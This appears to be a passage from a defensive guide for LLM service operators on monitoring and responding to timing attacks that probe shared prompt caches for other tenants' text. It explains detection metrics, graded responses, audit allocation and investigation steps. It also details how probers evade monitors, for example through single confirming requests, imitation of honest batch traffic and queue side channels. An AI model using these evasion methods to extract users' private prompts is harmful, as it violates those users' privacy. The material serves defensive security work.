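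The operator can do much of the testing without live probing by inserting artificial records into a copy of the log and running the monitor over it hundreds of times. The records should cover a fast search from one account, the same search spread over a day, a search split among several accounts, and a form whose later fields contain random values. They should also include a single confirming request. The monitor will probably miss it, so leaving it out would make the detection rate look better than it is.

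Live tests can fail silently if requests meant to miss the cache are served from it. Addagada accepted a timing run only if it passed several checks set in advance, including that the server's counters showed a hit rate below 5% for these requests. The operator can also adopt two of Addagada's other checks by rejecting response times too fast for the GPU to have computed the prompt and requiring two separate runs to agree.

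A test that detects every simulated search may still say little about the false alerts to expect. In the test of CacheSolidarity by Pennas and colleagues, one of the ten users was an attacker, a share 1,000 times higher than ten in 100,000. The operator therefore has to measure false alerts separately, on ordinary traffic. The results should include at least these measures, broken down by type of search or customer:

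| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Simulated searches that caused an alert, divided by all simulated searches |
| Requests before the alert | The median and the worst case |
| Planted values found before the alert | Cross-tenant hits that reached the invented value |
| False alerts per day | Alerts on ordinary traffic that a reviewer judged innocent |
| Lost cache reuse | The fall in the hit rate caused by automatic responses |

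The number of planted values found before an alert matters more than the number of requests made. An alert after 500 wrong guesses may still come in time, but an alert after three requests is too late if the second request confirmed a customer's name. CacheSolidarity isolates text instead of sending alerts, so Pennas and colleagues count lost cache reuse as its false positives.

Small tests can make operators too confident in a monitor. If the monitor detects all of 20 simulated searches, the operator can be 95% confident only that it detects at least 86% of such searches. To claim at least 90% with the same confidence, the operator needs 29 detections without a miss.

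Someone who knows the thresholds should also try to stay below them. Liu and colleagues let an attacker choose queries that resembled normal traffic, which reduced detection from 84.0% to 70.0% when 5% of the queries were attacks. The accuracy of the attacker's copy of the model also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. Evasion might not hurt a cache prober in this way, because they want to know whether a request hits the cache and don't need a useful answer.

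### Responding in order of harm

The response to an alert should depend on how much it would harm an innocent customer. From the least harmful to the most, the main options are:

| Response | What it does to a prober | What it costs an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|
| Give the account its own cache salt | Ends all hits on other tenants' text | Slower first tokens until the account's own cache fills |
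| Make the targeted blocks private | Ends hits on those blocks from every account except the creator's | Other tenants must recompute text they used to share |
| Throttle the account | Slows a search | Delayed or refused requests |
| Have a person review the account | Nothing until the reviewer acts | Staff may read private prompts |
| Suspend the account | Stops it completely | Loss of the service |

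Giving the customer a separate salt is the best response to an uncertain alert. In Addagada's measurements, computing a 2,119-token opening took 117 milliseconds longer than reusing it. An innocent customer would face that delay once for each long opening and then reuse their own copy. They would not see an error message or be accused of anything.

Because isolation has so little downside, the operator can use two thresholds. At the looser one, with a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor would automatically isolate 1,009 of the 100,000 accounts, including nine of the ten probers. Suspending them instead would cut off 1,000 innocent customers. Staff would review only the accounts that crossed a stricter threshold, such as the one that flags nine probers and ten innocent accounts.

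If several accounts seem to belong together, the operator should give each its own salt, because a shared salt would let accounts linked by mistake probe each other. The switch to the new salts should happen at a fixed time, such as the start of the next hour, since switching immediately after a hit could show the prober which guess was right.

The operator can leave the salt in place until a reviewer clears the account, or permanently if the logs show that the customer gained little from cache hits on other tenants' text.

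Making a block private, as SafeKV does automatically, is useful when many accounts seem to be probing the same text and the operator can't identify them all. But tenants who used the block for ordinary work also lose access to it. Throttling works best when it tightens the limit on distinct values. Operators should suspend an account only after an investigation produces evidence, and even then a prober can often open another account.

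None of these responses can undo what a prober has already learned. Sun and Xiao point out that a prober can get an answer from one short burst of requests, before any reaction begins.

### What flushing the cache achieves

An operator might also clear the cache, either after an alert or routinely. Addagada simulated flushing it at the end of each session, with 1,000 trials for each attack. The success rates given earlier were 19.5% (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 22.1%) for a model of PromptPeek, the attack by Wu and colleagues, and 9.8% (7.9 to 11.7%) for a model of InputSnatch, the attack by Zheng and colleagues. Flushing at the end of a session is too late to stop someone who probes while the victim's session is still active.

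Both simulated attacks succeeded every time without a defence and never succeeded when each tenant had a separate salt. Addagada explains that these extremes follow from how the simulation works, so only the results for partial defences such as flushing are informative. Even those results depend on fixed delays of 5 milliseconds for a cache hit and 50 for a miss.

Flushing the whole cache in response to an alert would slow down every tenant, and the targeted text would be cached again as soon as its owner resent it. Isolating the suspicious account gives longer protection with much less disruption. Flushing makes more sense after a configuration error has put several tenants' text in the same cache, once the operator has corrected the error and saved the records.

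### Dividing a limited audit budget

Staff may not have time to check the cache records of every tenant. KVGov, the defence that Addagada proposes, includes a method called ORIGAMI for deciding how often to audit each one. It gives tenant $i$ a value $v_i$, representing the harm if someone discovered that tenant's prompts, and an audit probability $p_i$. The prober knows these probabilities and picks the tenant with the highest expected payoff, $v_i(1-p_i)$. The operator wants to make that highest payoff as small as possible with a budget of $K$ audits. The solution is

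$$p_i = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{v_i}\right), \qquad \sum_i p_i = K,$$

where the operator adjusts $\lambda$ until the probabilities add up to the budget.

For example, suppose four tenants have values of 10, 5, 2 and 1, and staff can do two audits a day. Then $\lambda$ is 1.25 and the audit probabilities are 87.5%, 75%, 37.5% and zero. A prober gains 1.25 on average from any of the first three tenants and 1 from the last, so no target is much better than the others. If staff instead audited every tenant with 50% probability, the prober could gain 5 on average by choosing the most valuable one.

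Addagada reports that, with ten tenants and a budget of five, ORIGAMI reduced the prober's expected gain by 12.6% compared with random audits. The tenants' values were very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.63, where 0 means complete equality. So small a reduction is hard to reconcile with the formula. If random audits cover each tenant half the time, a reduction of only 12.6% would require at least nine of the ten tenants to be worth more than about 44% as much as the most valuable one, and the Gini coefficient could not then be as high as 0.63. The published comparison may score results differently, so an operator should calculate the benefit from its own tenants' values.

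In a second test with 50 tenants and ten audits per round, breaches fell by 58 to 67%. But the simulated attacker chose the tenant with the highest $v_i/(1-p_i)$, a score that increases with the chance of an audit. Addagada acknowledges that the results do not validate the formula, because this attacker doesn't try to avoid audits, and that the test still needs to be repeated with the right payoff.

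The method is still a reasonable way to decide whose blocks to check most often for unexpected cross-tenant hits. It depends on good estimates of $v_i$ and on audits that detect probing. A tenant whose value is below $\lambda$ gets no audits, so the operator may want to set a small minimum for every tenant.

### Investigating an alert

Evidence disappears quickly because the engine evicts blocks and the monitor deletes its hashes and their keys. After a serious alert, the operator should save the account's request records, a list of who created and later used the blocks the account hit, and the hash key needed to read these records. All of this should go in storage that few people can access. Zhang and colleagues also argue that operators of LLM applications should expect security failures and keep logs that support investigation as well as detection.

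The investigator should then find out whether the account hit other tenants' text beyond the part that everyone shares. Each request's cached-token count shows how much text matched, and the block records show who created it. The investigator should also check linked accounts, since one account may send the guess while another measures its effect. Misses can also reveal information, since someone who tests 300 names and gets three hits learns that the other 297 are probably not in the cache.

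If there were cross-tenant hits, the investigator needs to establish whose activity they revealed. Tenants other than the block's creator may also have used the text, and the prober cannot tell from the hit which tenants did. The length of the match shows which values the prober could confirm. A hit on a bank customer's account number is more serious than one on a holiday destination, because the account number identifies a person.

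The records can show what an account could have learned but can't prove that anyone measured the response times. An innocent explanation is more likely if the customer received full replies or the job continued after a cache hit. The operator can also ask the customer what the job was for, without describing the rule that flagged it.

Whether the operator has to tell anyone depends on its contracts, the data involved and the law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organization responsible for personal data must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A company that processes the data on its behalf must inform that organization without undue delay. Lawyers may have to decide whether a confirmed guess counts as a breach, so they should see the findings early. An LLM provider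 will often know only which business customer the hits affected, so the customer will have to identify the people concerned.

Investigators should also find out why the tenants could get cache hits on each other's text. If a fallback route dropped the cache salt, suspending one account leaves every other customer on that route exposed. The operator should fix the route and repeat the isolation test before closing the case.

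Staff can use the result of each review to improve the thresholds, but if they review only flagged accounts, they will never find the probers that the monitor missed. They should also review a small random sample of accounts that caused no alert. With ten probers in 100,000 accounts, a sample of 100 will almost certainly contain none, so a clean sample is weak evidence that nobody is probing.

### Researchers who audit caches

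Some flagged accounts will belong to researchers. Gu and colleagues used only their own accounts and random text in their audit. They reported their findings privately to the providers in October 2024 and allowed 60 days for fixes before publishing. The changes that followed included an end to cache sharing between organizations. Suspending their accounts would have delayed the discovery of a real leak.

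The operator can publish rules that permit this kind of research. The rules would require researchers to use only their own accounts and invented text, stay within normal rate limits, and report any sharing they find to a named contact. Researchers could register their accounts in advance so that staff recognize the traffic. If an account tries real customers' names or account numbers, the operator should investigate it like any other, even if its owner claims to be doing research.

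Automatic isolation can also mislead an honest auditor. If the monitor gives each of a researcher's two accounts its own salt, they will stop getting cache hits on each other's prompts, and the researcher may conclude that the service isolates every customer's cache. The operator should exempt registered test accounts, including its own, from automatic isolation.

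## What monitoring cannot detect

Monitoring cannot detect some probing, however well an operator sets the thresholds. A prober may get the answer before their requests form a pattern, or may send traffic that matches an honest customer's.

### One request can be enough

Someone who already has a text and wants to know whether it is in the cache needs only one request. As Addagada points out, larger blocks don't change this, because the prober supplies the whole block. The monitoring rules for near-duplicates, branches and distinct values all need a count above one, so a single request doesn't trigger them. The prober has the answer when the first token arrives, so even an immediate alert comes too late to prevent the leak.

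The block records will show a cross-tenant hit afterwards, which helps the operator find out whose text was exposed. But the prober also learns something from a miss, which leaves only one ordinary request in the log.

Defences that react to suspicious use have the same gap. In their work on Isonomy, Sun and Xiao tested two of them with a 7,168-token text on two servers. On their scale from 0 to 1, a probe of an unprotected cache scored 0.25, which is fairly low because queueing hid much of the timing difference. The first probe of a text under CacheSolidarity still scored 0.23. When the researchers applied Mirage's delays to recorded traffic, an account's first probe scored 0.24. Later probes scored at most about 0.05 under either defence. Both defences therefore work only from the second request, so they don't stop a prober who needs just one.

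Some applications can stop even a single probe by checking permissions. A bank knows which account numbers belong to each customer, so its assistant can reject a question about someone else's account before the prompt reaches the cache. The rejection depends only on who is asking and what they typed, so it reveals nothing about what is cached. The assistant should give the same rejection for account numbers that don't exist. A travel site can't do this, because any customer is allowed to ask about Orlando in August.

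### A prober can look like an honest customer

Even when probing takes a burst of requests, it can blend in with honest customers' traffic, such as the document-classification batches that Sun and Xiao describe in *Where the Savings Go*. If the prober's account and batches resemble those of honest customers, the only difference is the text of the requests.

A general limit on detectors shows what follows. Take any rule that uses timing, lengths, settings and account details but not the text or the cache hits. If it flags a share $D$ of probers and a share $F$ of the honest customers they imitate, then

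$$D - F \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the total variation distance between the two kinds of traffic, the largest difference in probability that any such rule could find. With perfect imitation, $\delta$ is zero and the rule cannot flag probers more often than honest customers. An operator who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.005% would then catch one prober in 20,000. To catch half of the probers, the operator would have to flag half of the honest batch customers too.

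Real imitation is harder because the prober has to know what honest batches look like and hold an account that could plausibly send them. An operator can make such accounts harder to get, for example by verifying a business before accepting large batches from it. Imitation can also make the prober's measurement less accurate. For a 4,096-token text, Sun and Xiao's score stayed at 1.00 when their requests had realistic reply lengths, but fell to between 0.88 and 0.92 with realistic prompt lengths.

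Small mistakes in the imitation also add up. If each batch differs from an honest one by $\delta = 0.02$, a rule that examines 100 independent batches could have an advantage of up to $1 - 0.98^{100} = 0.87$. A monitor that accumulates evidence may therefore catch a persistent imitator, but it will rarely catch someone who sends only one convincing batch.

The operator could also give every customer in the imitated group a separate salt. This would remove the signal for a prober in the group, but honest customers would no longer benefit from other tenants' cached text. The prober could then imitate another group that still shares a cache.

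### A refusal can reveal the hit

A prober's hits may be the only thing that distinguishes them from other users, so an operator might want to refuse or slow any request that would hit another tenant's text. But a prober who gets an error for one text and an answer for another learns which one is in the cache, without measuring response times.

If a rule refuses a share $q$ of the requests that would hit and a share $r$ of otherwise identical requests that would miss, the refusal alone gives the prober an advantage of $|q - r|$. For example, a rule that refuses 90% of hits and 1% of misses gives an advantage of 0.89. The advantage is zero only if the two shares are equal, in which case the rule's refusals don't depend on whether a request would hit.

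Other visible reactions leak information in the same way, as the flags in CacheSolidarity do. Slowing a reply avoids this only if the delayed reply is indistinguishable from a cache miss, which Isonomy tries to achieve.

Logging hits silently is safe because the customer sees no difference, but acting on the log can reveal them. Suppose staff suspend half of the accounts whose one suspicious request was a hit, and 1% of comparable accounts whose request missed. A suspension is then evidence of a hit, and the attacker's advantage is 0.49, the difference between the two rates. This adds little on an ordinary shared cache, where the response time has already revealed the hit, but it could reopen the leak on a service that hides hits. Waiting until the next hour to act can hide which of many guesses was right, but it doesn't help if the attacker made only one.

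### A hit also speeds up other requests

Serving engines process their queue in steps that each handle a limited amount of work, so when one request skips a cached prefix, all the requests behind it are processed sooner. On an otherwise idle vLLM server, Sun and Xiao found that a 1,024-token hit made each of 16 queued requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier, which is the full time saved by the hit. A prober who sent some of those requests can infer the hit from their timing, even if the operator disguises the reply to the request that hit.

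To test this on a busy server, Sun and Xiao replayed recorded production traffic on one vLLM instance at up to half its capacity. A single measurement detected cached texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98. At a quarter and half of capacity, however, the response time of the request that hit the cache gave an advantage of only −0.03 to 0.19 for a 1,024-token text. A monitor or defence based only on that response time would miss most of the leak.

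The figure of 0.98 comes from the second and third of three runs. A design flaw in the first run lowered the advantage for 256-token texts to between 0.50 and 0.94. The researchers corrected the flaw before the second run and then repeated the test with every setting fixed in advance, which makes the result more convincing. A second traffic recording, mostly of short requests, also gave at least 0.98.

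A monitor that tracks who created each block would still log the cross-tenant hit. But it might not show who learned from it, because the queued requests can come from another account and contain nothing suspicious. The hit can also become visible through which other entries the server evicts, since it can keep text in memory, or through the time saved, since a GPU that has been idle can run its next steps faster.

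Adding small random delays to replies doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Addagada's simulation, random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds almost completely stopped a model of PromptPeek. But when Sun and Xiao added the same noise to their recordings from a server at up to half load, the attacker's advantage stayed above 0.98. On an idle server, they needed average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply to reduce the advantage to 0.1, depending on text length and the type of measurement.

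### Any visible benefit is also a signal

Sun and Xiao prove that a customer who can observe a benefit from other people's cached text, such as a faster reply or a lower bill, can also use that benefit to learn about the text. This limit applies to monitoring and to every other defence that keeps a shared cache.

Suppose $k$ other accounts hold a text, and the service lets no customer within its rate limits detect any one of them with an advantage above $\varepsilon$. If $R$ is the range of possible benefits, the most that a customer can gain on average from the other accounts' use of the text is

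$$G \le R\,k\,\varepsilon.$$

For example, if response times range from zero to two seconds, one other account holds the text, and the allowed leakage is 0.01, the average gain is at most 20 milliseconds. If the service allows no leakage, customers gain nothing from each other's text. The provider can still save computation, but only if it hides the savings from customers.

The bound is much weaker for popular text. If 1,000 accounts hold the text in this example, the bound allows a gain of 20 seconds, ten times the whole range, so it rules out nothing. This fits the advice to share an application's public instructions and isolate what customers write.

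Monitoring doesn't show how a service could share popular text safely without knowing in advance which text is public. One idea, borrowed from file storage, is to share a text only after a secret number of accounts have sent it. But a prober with enough accounts can push the count past that number and then detect a victim's use of the text, if the prober knows when the victim sends it.

The proof assumes that the other accounts' later requests don't depend on the content of the replies, and that the time a step takes depends on the amount of work in it, not on the content of the tokens. Mixture-of-experts models don't meet the second condition because they send different tokens through different parts of the network. The proof also doesn't cover customers who exceed the rate limits. None of these exceptions lets an operator keep the benefit of sharing private text and remove the leak by monitoring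 traffic.

### What limits probers in practice

Most probers face more obstacles than these arguments suggest, though an operator can depend on only some of them.

Reconstructing unknown text takes many requests. Sun and colleagues needed 258, including controls, to recover eight positions of their planted text, even with only four candidates per position. With 2,048 candidates per position, the same procedure would take 98,370 requests. In two other live tests with eight candidates, the researchers had to stop because one request in each missed text that should have been cached.

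An operator can expect to notice 100,000 related requests, and can rely on long, unpredictable text being difficult to reconstruct. But a prober who can narrow the candidates to a handful may need only a few hundred requests, which are much easier to miss.

Confirming that a text is in the cache reveals less than reconstructing it, and the prober must already have the text. That requirement protects a random password well, but not a customer's name or a public document. The prober can't tell from a hit which customer sent the text, although Sun and colleagues warn that a hit narrows down the sender more when few customers share the cache.

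A confirmed document can also reveal something about a private question. In *Where the Savings Go*, a simulated victim queried a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages and inserts them into the prompt. A prober who knew when the victim asked and had four candidate passages identified the one retrieved first in 85 to 97% of cases, depending on the load. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

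Testing a long list of candidate texts produces false positives, even when the test is very accurate. At up to half load, Sun and Xiao's test reported "cached" in 732 of 733 trials with cached text and in one of 782 trials with uncached text. At these rates, if one candidate in 100 is cached, a positive result is right about 89% of the time. If only one in 1,000 is cached, the figure falls to 44%, and the researchers' more cautious estimate is at least 14%. False positives make large searches less useful, but they barely protect someone whose text the prober already has good reason to expect.

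Probing also becomes harder when a service has several servers with separate caches, because a request can hit only text stored on the server that handles it. Sun and Xiao measured the following advantages for a 1,024-token text:

| Servers and routing | Quarter load | Half load |
|---|---|---|
| One server | At least 0.98 | At least 0.98 |
| Two servers, requests go where their text is cached | 0.88 | 0.87 |
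| Four servers, requests go where their text is cached | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Two servers take turns, one probe | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Four servers take turns, one probe | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Two servers take turns, one probe on each | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Four servers take turns, one probe on each | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Rotating requests among servers is a weak defence, because it reduces cache hits for honest customers as much as for the prober. With $N$ servers, any request has a $1/N$ chance of reaching the one that holds the text. Sending requests to the server that has their text cached restores the benefit for customers, but it also restores most of the prober's signal.

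Eviction also gives uneven protection. On one server running at three-quarters of its capacity, the prober's advantage fell as low as 0.66. At that point, the server had already discarded the text in 26 to 32% of the trials where the victim had sent it. This protection disappears when traffic falls, and a provider loses it by promising to keep text for a fixed time. Sun and colleagues therefore treat routing, rate limits and the prober's budget as conditions for an attack rather than security controls.

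Large commercial services may not leak information through the response times of other queued requests. In the Isonomy study, Sun and Xiao could tell a very long prompt from a short one by timing the response to that prompt, but not by timing the response to an unrelated request. A long prompt adds more work than a cache hit would save, so a cache hit should be even harder to detect from an unrelated request's response time.

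| Service | Advantage from the request's own response time | Upper bound from another request's response time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.997 | 0.019 |
| OpenAI | 0.793 | 0.037 |
| Gemini | 0.992 | 0.035 |

All three upper bounds were within measurement noise. Sun and Xiao calculate from the largest that another request could reveal a hit with an advantage of at most 0.074. A smaller test on OpenAI also found no effect, but its upper bound was 0.138. The requests in that test shared a cached prefix and were more likely to reach the same machine. These results are good evidence for the routes tested, but the response time of the request that hits can still reveal the hit.

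An operator with a few servers can't assume the same is true of its own service, but it can run the same kind of test. If a long prompt visibly delays unrelated requests, the queue can leak information. If it doesn't, the operator can rely on that result only until the routing, hardware or amount of traffic changes.

### What monitoring still finds under isolation

Isolation makes cross-tenant hits much easier to interpret. On a shared cache, a monitor has to pick out a few probes among thousands of innocent hits. If the salts work, there should be no hits between groups except on text that the operator shares on purpose. Any other hit is then worth investigating, even if it comes from a single well-aimed request. The operator may be too late to protect that text, but can fix the fault before it exposes more.

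A test on one server doesn't reach every place where salts can fail, such as shared storage tiers. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* examined three connectors that link vLLM to such a tier, and none passed the salt on. SGLang had the same fault in version 0.5.8.post1 but kept salted requests apart in version 0.5.20, so an upgrade or rollback can change who shares a cache.

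If a fault drops the salt from the storage key, a request under one salt can load text that only requests under another salt have stored. The monitor can detect this from the engine's count of tokens loaded from common storage. It should get each tenant's identity from the gateway that authenticated the request, because a storage key without the salt doesn't distinguish tenants.

Gateways can also undo a provider's isolation, as Fahey found with OpenRouter, and the resulting leak may be intermittent. Sun and colleagues tested a gateway with two provider credentials. Customers could get cache hits on each other's text in all three trials where the gateway happened to choose the same credential for both, and in none of the three where it chose different ones. Three of the five gateways they studied choose a credential separately for each request, so an isolation test can pass and then fail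 later the same day.

An operator can't tell from a gateway's overall hit rate whether the separation between users' caches has failed. They need to log the provider credential, cache identifier and any fallback route alongside each request's cached-token count. Sun and colleagues also suggest planting a unique text, or canary, in a protected prompt. If a test account that should have no access to that prompt's cache gets a hit on the canary, the separation has failed.

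Monitoring can also detect attempted attacks that isolation has already blocked. A prober may not know that the cache is isolated, and may send hundreds of guesses that can only hit their own earlier requests. Addagada recommends auditing for such probing even when every tenant has a salt. The operator then has time to investigate, because the prober learns nothing about other tenants. If the guesses all concern one company's customers, the operator may also be able to warn that company.

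A stolen key or a hijacked AI agent is more urgent because guesses made through it normally use the owner's salt, so they can still hit the owner's cached prompts. If the monitor finds such a search, the operator should contact the owner and replace the key immediately.
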